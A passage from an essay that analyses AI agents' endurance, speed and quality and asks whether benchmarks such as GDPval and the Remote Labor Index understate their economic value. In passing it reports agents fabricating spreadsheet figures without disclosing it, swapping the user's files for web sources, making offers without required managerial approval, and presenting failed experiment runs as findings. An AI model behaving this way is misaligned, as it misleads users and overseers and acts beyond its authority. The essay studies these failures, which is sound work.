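Speed also affects u. An agent may need a person after a certain amount of work, rather than a certain amount of time, because it has run out of instructions or reached a decision it can't make. If it can do 16 hours' worth of human work between questions and works 8.8 times as fast as a person, it will stop after 1.8 hours. Its hours factor is then 1.2 instead of 3.0. OpenAI's researchers had to step in on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the top row of the table is probably more accurate than the bottom one for difficult work.

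### How much faster agents are, and how much worse

No real agent matches a person in both speed and quality. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, giving 16 office tasks to both people and agents. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, administrative calculation, writing and design, and included matching invoices and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and ran four agents on every task, for a total of 48 human attempts and 64 agent attempts. A program checked the results at several stages.

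The agents took 88.6% less time than the people, which makes them 8.8 times as fast. They still took 88.3% less time on tasks that both sides completed, so their speed doesn't come mainly from giving up early on tasks they failed. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while the two agents whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. If those are percentages of the human rate, the agents succeeded between 0.51 and 0.68 times as often, so assuming 0.5 slightly underestimates them. Some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read the scanned bills it had to enter in a spreadsheet, so it made up plausible numbers and handed in the result without mentioning this. Another struggled to read company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for different ones.

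The comparison is small and its agents are old, including two that ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are several generations behind current models. The people could use any tools, and about a quarter of their attempts involved AI, so the 8.8 figure does not compare agents with unaided people.

No 2026 study repeats the whole comparison with newer agents. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest on quality. It put agents in simulated jobs for a day, with other AI models playing the colleagues, and had 54 professionals do some of the same workdays. On the 27 tasks graded the same way for both, the average agent's pass rate on technical checks was 26 percentage points higher than the professionals'. On checks of discretion, such as keeping a colleague's secret, the agent's lead was one point, which could easily be chance.

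The conditions were harder for the professionals, though. They didn't know the company, and their simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. Each agent step, by contrast, took 30 simulated seconds, no matter how much the agent read. The study therefore can't measure speed, and it probably exaggerates the agents' lead in quality. Still, it shows that the quality factor could now be above 1 for some technical work.

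The agents' typical mistake in that study was to act without asking. In one task, an agent ran a television station's schedule and had to get the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. The best agent made the offer without approval in two of its three attempts. An agent like this has a long u because it does not stop to ask, but it spends some of the extra hours on decisions that a person then has to undo.

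Estimates of the accepted share vary widely with the type of work and the standard used to judge it. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that the best agent completed 97.7% of routine workplace tasks, compared with 43% two years earlier. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on healthcare and finance tasks that would take a professional about 14 to 17 hours on average. The best agent met every requirement in only about 24% of attempts, and at least 90% of the requirements in about 60%. *Kolab* (2026) found that people working alongside agents kept the agent's output unchanged 57% of the time in legal work and 79% in science and computing.

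Agents' speed relative to people also varies by task. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to estimate how long they and a skilled person would need for the same tasks. The agents expected no advantage on short tasks and roughly a tenfold one on long tasks. These are guesses, but they fit the pattern of other evidence. Agents can be much slower than people at operating a web page through its buttons and menus. The set-ups that *ComponentBench* (2026) timed took from 3.7 to 21.5 times as long as a person. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* describes another 2026 study, which reports that an agent does about fifty times as much work per session as a chatbot. That study compares two AI products from the company that supplied the data, so it doesn't measure the gap between agents and people.

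Halving the output also assumes that rejected work is worthless but does no harm. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that errors which get past a reviewer create more work later, so average time savings overstate what an organisation gains. As a check, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task. If a tool saves 40 minutes per task and lets one more defect through in every 20 tasks, the result is 800 minutes. The tool loses time overall if a typical defect takes longer than that to fix.

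### Dividing the gap with logarithms

An agent doing the specialist's job at 8.8 times her speed, with half its work accepted, produces 5.2 × 8.8 × 0.5, or about 23 times as much as she does. Subtraction gives no single figure for how much of the extra output comes from endurance.

If we ignore quality, the agent produces 46 times as much as the specialist. Suppose we first let the specialist work without stopping. Her output rises from 1 to 5.2, and speeding her up then raises it to 46, so endurance accounts for 9% of the gain. If we speed her up first, her output rises from 1 to 8.8, and working without stopping then raises it to 46. Endurance now accounts for 83% of the gain, although the agent is the same in both cases.

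Banks have the same problem when they want to know which part of a forecast was wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts sales of 16 units at $2 each, but the firm sells 10 units at $1 each. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 revenue error to price, while correcting the volume first attributes only $10 to it. In both examples, the order determines which factor is assigned their joint effect.

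One remedy that Mei and Lin describe is to average over all the possible orders, a method called the Shapley value. It would give endurance 46% in the example without quality. Another is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log(5.2 × 8.8) = log 5.2 + log 8.8

Each factor then contributes the same amount wherever it comes in the order. The division is fair in the sense that a doubling from longer hours counts as much as a doubling from faster work. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) proved that the logarithm is the only measure of relative change for which successive changes add up, a rise and the fall that reverses it have the same size, and small changes match ordinary percentages. Percentages lack the second property, since a price that rises from 200 to 250 goes up by 25%, but one that falls from 250 to 200 goes down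 by 20%. Economists divide growth in a similar way. For example, *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) splits changes in the logarithm of output among labour, capital, energy and technology.

Using natural logarithms, endurance contributes 1.65 in the specialist's job, speed contributes 2.17 and quality contributes −0.69. The endurance share is therefore

1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 2.17 − 0.69) = 53%

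The table repeats the calculation for the other situations, with the same speed and quality throughout.

| Situation | Endurance factor | Total advantage | Endurance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one person can do the job | 5.2 | 23 | 53% |
| Agent needs a person after 16 hours | 3.0 | 13 | 43% |
| Agent needs a person after two hours | 1.25 | 5.5 | 13% |
| People already cover the job in shifts | 1.11 | 4.9 | 7% |

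In the last row, the total advantage is output per dollar of pay, assuming an hour of the agent costs the same as an hour at the basic wage. Real agents are usually much cheaper, and including their lower price as another factor would reduce the endurance share to below 7%.

### When worse work raises the endurance share

The quality term is negative because the agent's work is worse than the person's. It reduces the total gap, so each positive term is a larger share of it. Without the quality term, endurance would account for 43% of the gap in the specialist's job instead of 53%. In the job that people already cover in shifts, speed's share is 137% and quality's is −44%.

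The calculation gives absurd results when the acceptance rate is very low. If reviewers accepted only a tenth of the agent's work, endurance would account for 108% of the gap. If they accepted about one part in 46, the agent and the person would produce the same amount, leaving no gap to divide. The endurance share can therefore rise just because the agent is getting worse. The 43% figure is easier to interpret, since it is endurance's share of the agent's advantages before its mistakes are subtracted.

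Some of the gap outside endurance has little to do with intelligence either. The same model would run faster on faster chips without being any smarter, and an agent that writes a file in one go saves typing time that has little to do with understanding the task. Part of the speed advantage surely does come from ability, since a worker who sees the right approach at once wastes less time on wrong ones, but the 2025 comparison did not separate that part from the rest. Quality is the closest of the three terms to intelligence, and in this example it favours the person.

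### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the specialist's job, with its endurance share of 53%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Endurance factor | Endurance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's stamina | 1.00 to 0.90 | 4.9 to 5.4 | 52% to 53% |
| Hours factor | 4.2 (full-time week) to 6.6 (German average) | 4.5 to 7.1 | 50% to 57% |
| Agent's speed | 10 to 3 | 5.2 | 51% to 80% |
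| Share of work accepted | 98% to 24% | 5.2 | 43% to 69% |
| Hours before the agent needs a person | 2 to 64 | 1.25 to 4.2 | 13% to 49% |
| Whether people already work the night shift | yes or no | 1.11 to 5.2 | 7% to 53% |

The estimate depends most on whether the night hours would otherwise be wasted, and next on how long the agent can run before it needs a person's help. Either factor can remove most of the benefit of endurance. Stamina hardly matters, so better studies of fatigue would barely change the estimate, even though people usually mean fatigue when they say that machines don't get tired.

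Speed and quality don't change the endurance factor, but they affect how important it is relative to everything else, and at the extremes they determine whether the agent has any advantage. An agent that took 3.7 times as long as the specialist and had half its work accepted would produce only about 70% as much in a year, even if it never stopped.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Adding parallel copies shrinks the endurance share further. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started,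 and another model then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof so that a computer could check it.

At 40 hours a week, 88 hours of work takes 2.2 weeks, or about 15 days. The agents worked without stopping and finished in less than four days, which shortened the elapsed time by a factor of 4.2. That mattered because OpenAI was in a race. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced closely related results 12 hours before OpenAI did. If the agents had worked 40 hours a week, OpenAI would have been more than a week behind.

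The number of agents and their speed contributed far more than endurance. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. Epoch AI estimates that people think at a rate of 30,000 tokens an hour, so the agents did as much thinking in 88 hours as about 49,000 people working non-stop. On the logarithmic scale, endurance's factor of 4.2 is then only 12% of the combined effect of endurance, numbers and speed. Tokens are a crude measure of thought, but the endurance share is not very sensitive to the conversion rate. It would be 16% at a million tokens per human hour, the top of Epoch's other estimate.

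Both percentages leave out ability, which has no obvious measure here. A model too weak to find the proof would have gained nothing from working through the night, however many copies OpenAI ran. The agents also had a good starting point, since Quanta Magazine traces their approach to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI also says that during the 88 hours its staff moved agents over from other problems, passed useful findings between groups and switched to a newer version of the model. It does not say how long the agents could have gone without this help. If they had needed it every two hours, and staff had been there only from nine to five on weekdays, the same 88 hours of work would have taken about 12 days.

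## Do human-level benchmarks understate economic impact?

An agent that matches a specialist on every task might do the work of about five specialists, or it might cut labour costs by only a tenth at a firm with a night shift. Its benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

People still use such scores to judge how close AI is to replacing workers. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. Mollick thinks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, almost meets that definition. He adds that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

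Some economists and investors think scores like these understate AI's importance because they don't count the extra hours it can work. Others think the scores overstate it because the tests are much tidier than real work. Much of the disagreement is about how long people need to check the AI's work.

### GDPval and the cost of checking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of the same name, which measures whether AI can produce professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

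This comparison ignores time, so a report that took a model four minutes can tie with one that took a person all day. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimated times and costs separately. The experts needed an average of 404 minutes and $361 per task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about four and a half minutes. An expert then needed 109 minutes to check its output, at a cost of $86.

GPT-5's work beat the person's 39% of the time. If an expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is better than a person's, the expected time per task is

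(4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes

An expert using GPT-5 finishes only 1.39 times as fast as without AI, even though the model is 90 times as fast as a person. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and does the task alone whenever the result falls short, the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast.

Endurance adds almost nothing here. Having GPT-5 work overnight would save the expert at most four and a half minutes per attempt, which would raise the gain from 1.39 to 1.45. GPT-5 could produce more than 2,000 pieces of work in a week, but an expert who spent 40 hours only checking them could get through just 22.

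This calculation is strict because it assumes the expert redoes every task on which the model's work isn't better than the person's. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. Only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only work that poor, at most 18% of tasks would need redoing, and the gain from trying the model once would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. The calculation also assumes that nobody needs to check a person's work. However, it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses.

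### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger jobs. Its 240 projects, which include architectural plans, animations and data analysis, came mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The mean project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. An agent completes a project if human judges decide that its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

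In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 the best, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours of clock time per project. A freelancer who started the average project at 9 a.m. on Monday and worked eight hours a day would finish on Thursday afternoon, 77 hours later. An agent that used its full 24 hours would finish on Tuesday morning, two days sooner, but the score gives no credit for speed.

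The time saved is greatest on long projects, and agents were no less likely to complete those than short ones. METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, therefore describe this index poorly. In GDPval, however, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The kind of work may matter more than its length. Agents can finish some digital art that would take a person hours in minutes, but they still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

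### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and building interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own Google account, and one attempt without human help.

The best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task" because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. One model planned an experiment with so little computing time that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

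*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Scores on other recent tests vary widely. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that take a professional several hours. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of 12% on tasks from fields such as chip design and biology. Whether an AI counts as human-level therefore depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how strictly they mark them.

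GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test all have the agent work alone until it submits a result. None of them measures how long an agent would work in an ordinary job before it needed a person, which was one of the most important inputs to the endurance share.

### The case that scores are too low

Carl Shulman and Tunguz make the simplest argument for a larger impact, which is that an agent can also work while people are off duty. A test that compares single pieces of work leaves out what the agent produces in those hours.

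Tests built from existing work also leave out jobs that nobody commissions today. Suppose a shopkeeper would pay up to $50 for a sales forecast. She wouldn't hire an expert at $361, the average expert cost of a GDPval task, so the forecast wouldn't appear in a collection of paid work. GPT-5's average cost per task was about 76 cents, well below the $50 she would pay.

But the forecast is still not worth having if she has to pay an expert $86 to check it. Cheap work becomes useful mainly where the customer can see at once that it is right, or where mistakes do little harm. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the frontier model Fable 5.2 is also already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. That may change, because according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster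 than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

Mazeika and colleagues measure part of the economic effect with autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when the client uses the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, for each one. Suppose one project costs $200 and another costs $1,000, and an agent can do only the first, for $50. The total falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is 12.5%. Because the list of projects is fixed, the measure can't include the shopkeeper's forecast. But it also leaves out money spent on failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects the agent would get right.

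### Growth models and working hours

Some forecasts of AI's economic impact treat AI systems as additional workers, so their results depend on how many hours each system works. Shulman counted every hour of the year, while Epoch assumed an eight-hour day in its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, agents can do tasks at least as well as people without supervision, and can copy themselves. This definition doesn't mention working hours, but the two worlds could differ in hours even if AI had the same benchmark scores in both, because an agent can keep working after a tool's user would have gone home.

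In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) finds that economies where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce gain a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more over Tool World by 2045. Partial use of agents brings much smaller gains. Giving up Agent World would be justified only if doing so brought benefits outside the model, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

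The date when AI agents make up 90% of an economy's research workforce depends on whether the workforce is measured by head count or by hours worked. If agents got as much done per hour as people and never stopped, they would work 90% of the research hours once they made up 65% of the head count. Counting each agent as one ordinary worker would therefore date the change too late. The error may be small, though, because agents can copy themselves and, with enough chips, could go from 65% to 90% of the head count quickly.

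*GATE* (2025) models which tasks AI automates as its capabilities grow. Users can change how strongly AI depends on human input, which is close to the point in dispute. If people remain essential to most work, more AI hours add little, as Amdahl's law implies. The model also includes the cost of adding computing power and other equipment quickly.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from the share of cognitive work that AI automates between 2026 and 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. In such a model, AI's longer hours would have to appear as higher productivity or more automated work, so multiplying the results by 4.9 would make no sense.

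Forecasters are most likely to miss the value of endurance if they assume that an agent that matches humans on a benchmark will do the work of one employee. Forecasts based on computing power or the share of work automated avoid this mistake, though they may have other flaws.

### The case that scores are too high

Benchmark instructions are usually clearer than those at work. GDPval's tasks come with all the information needed, whereas an employee often has to work out what the client wants and where the figures are. An agent that misunderstands the job can spend a whole night on the wrong one. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of less detailed instructions by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

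Better models may not need much less checking either. The Decoder describes a test of knowledge work on which Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, failures that a supervisor notices quickly. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a supervisor could find only by comparing several sources.

Firms could have a second AI check the first one's work overnight. If an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong and the checker misses one mistake in ten, 1% of jobs go out with an error. But if both tend to make the same mistakes, all 10% could get through. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, found that agents from different companies misread the same workplace policies. Choosing the best of six models for each task still improved the results, so their mistakes did not overlap completely.

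The Center for AI Safety has more direct evidence from an AI judge it built for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until its decisions on older models agreed with those of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8% and people passed 8.3%. If a firm relied on this judge to check work overnight, more than half of the work it approved would be unacceptable to people.

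AI checkers can still be useful. The same organisation had a critic agent review each project and send it back for improvement, and reports that this led to better work. The AI judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order. Overnight checking can therefore improve the work a person receives in the morning, even if that person still has to decide whether to accept it.

### When people and institutions set the pace

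Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly this happens. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. An agent that worked through the night could find a promising drug sooner, but patients would not respond to it any faster.

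Benchmarks tend to exclude the jobs in which an agent's extra hours would help least. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A high score on the remaining projects is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do the excluded ones.

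Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents. This matters for endurance because agents are hardest to leave running overnight on work that has no reliable check.

Many AI executives disagree, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They expect AI to become powerful enough to overcome such obstacles and compress a century of progress into a few years. They could be right about much more capable systems, but their claim is about intelligence rather than endurance. Working without sleep would not give an agent of ordinary ability any special power to shorten a trial or persuade a regulator.

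However, organisational limits are a good reason to expect the effects to come late but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay small, because today's obstacles may be gone in ten years. Kapoor and colleagues start from the clinical trial and ask whether regulators could accept faster methods, such as computer simulation. Firms will also have more reason to change their procedures once agents can work at night. A warehouse that doesn't unload trucks at 2 a.m. might start if most of its trucks arrived then.

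Epoch's experience also suggests that test scores can understate progress. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. If testers keep dropping tasks that AI has mastered, scores can stay low while staff give AI more of their work.

Endurance makes meeting that standard more valuable. If every piece of work needs repair, no one can use what an agent produces overnight until someone comes in and fixes it. Once the work is reliably good enough to use without repair, the agent's overnight work is useful right away. An improvement from 95% to 100% of Epoch's requirements could therefore matter far more than one from 65% to 82%.

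### Equal scores, different weeks

Suppose two agents each get 80% of jobs right on a test and take one hour per job. Agent A needs a person's help after every hour of running, and Agent B after every 48 hours. Their supervisor works from nine to five on weekdays, answers at once, and restarts the agent before going home. She spends ten minutes on each answer and six minutes checking each finished job.

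The table compares the agents with people who work equally fast and also get 80% right. The shift team covers the whole week and loses 15 minutes of every eight-hour shift to handovers. Human hours include the time spent checking work, whether agents or people did it.

| Worker | Hours of useful work a week | Accepted jobs | Human hours | Human minutes per accepted job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 32 | 44 | 83 |
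| Agent A, needs a person every hour | 45 | 36 | 12 | 20 |
| Agent B, needs a person every two days | 152 | 122 | 16 | 8 |
| Shift team | 163 | 130 | 184 | 85 |

All four agents would get the same score on the test. But Agent B completes 3.4 times as many acceptable jobs in a week as Agent A, because A stops an hour after the supervisor leaves and B runs until Sunday afternoon.

The choice of comparison also matters. Agent B produces far more than one person but slightly less than the shift team. A firm that already has a shift team would therefore gain no output by switching to the agent, but it would save more than nine-tenths of the human hours. Whether that saving justifies the switch depends on wages and the agent's price.

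The result is very different if checking is slow. Suppose each job took 109 minutes to check, as in GDPval, and one supervisor had 40 hours a week for everything. Agent A would then deliver about 16 accepted jobs a week and Agent B about 17, both roughly half of what one person produces. Agent B's supervisor can keep up with all the agent's work only if checking takes no more than about 15 minutes per job. Below that, a tie on a benchmark can greatly understate what an agent adds. At 109 minutes, the firm would do better to give the work to a person, despite the tie.

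### What a better test would report

A test of economic value would count the usable work completed by fixed times. Testers could hand over the same queue of jobs at 5 p.m. on a Friday, then count the usable results on Monday morning, a week later and a month later. The Monday count would show whether the agent could keep going without help, and the one-month count would show whether its work got worse.

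The same test should record every minute people spend explaining the job, answering questions, checking the work and repairing it. METR's pilot study comes close, because its eight-hour limit applied to "active human time" instead of elapsed time. Recording both active and elapsed time would show whether an agent saves people's attention, calendar time or neither.

Even just adding the running time makes an ordinary score more informative. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra's score is only about a tenth higher, but Astra would successfully complete roughly twice as many tasks per hour.

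Costs should include failed attempts. At a success rate of 41.3%, an agent makes an average of 2.4 attempts for every project it completes. If each attempt by Fable 5.2 cost $150, the budget the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5, a completed project would cost $363. That is well below the average project price of $633 but above the median of $200. Paying someone to identify the successful attempts would add to the $363.

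Benchmarks should also measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to do this. Two agents might both average 80%, one by always succeeding on the same 80% of jobs and the other by succeeding on any given job four times out of five. A firm could learn which jobs to leave with the first agent overnight, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. Testers can tell the two apart only by repeating the same jobs several times.

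Finally, the test should compare the agent with both a single person and a team working in shifts, using the same jobs and the same acceptance standard. Without the shift team, the test would count night work as an advantage of the agent, even though people may already be working those hours.

Such a test would be expensive. GDPval's experts took more than an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. The four workers in the example would complete about 400 jobs in a week, so grading them all at that pace would take one person ten weeks. Grading a random sample would cut the cost. Using AI judges would cut it further, but they tend to pass too much of the newest models' work, and people would have to correct for that first.
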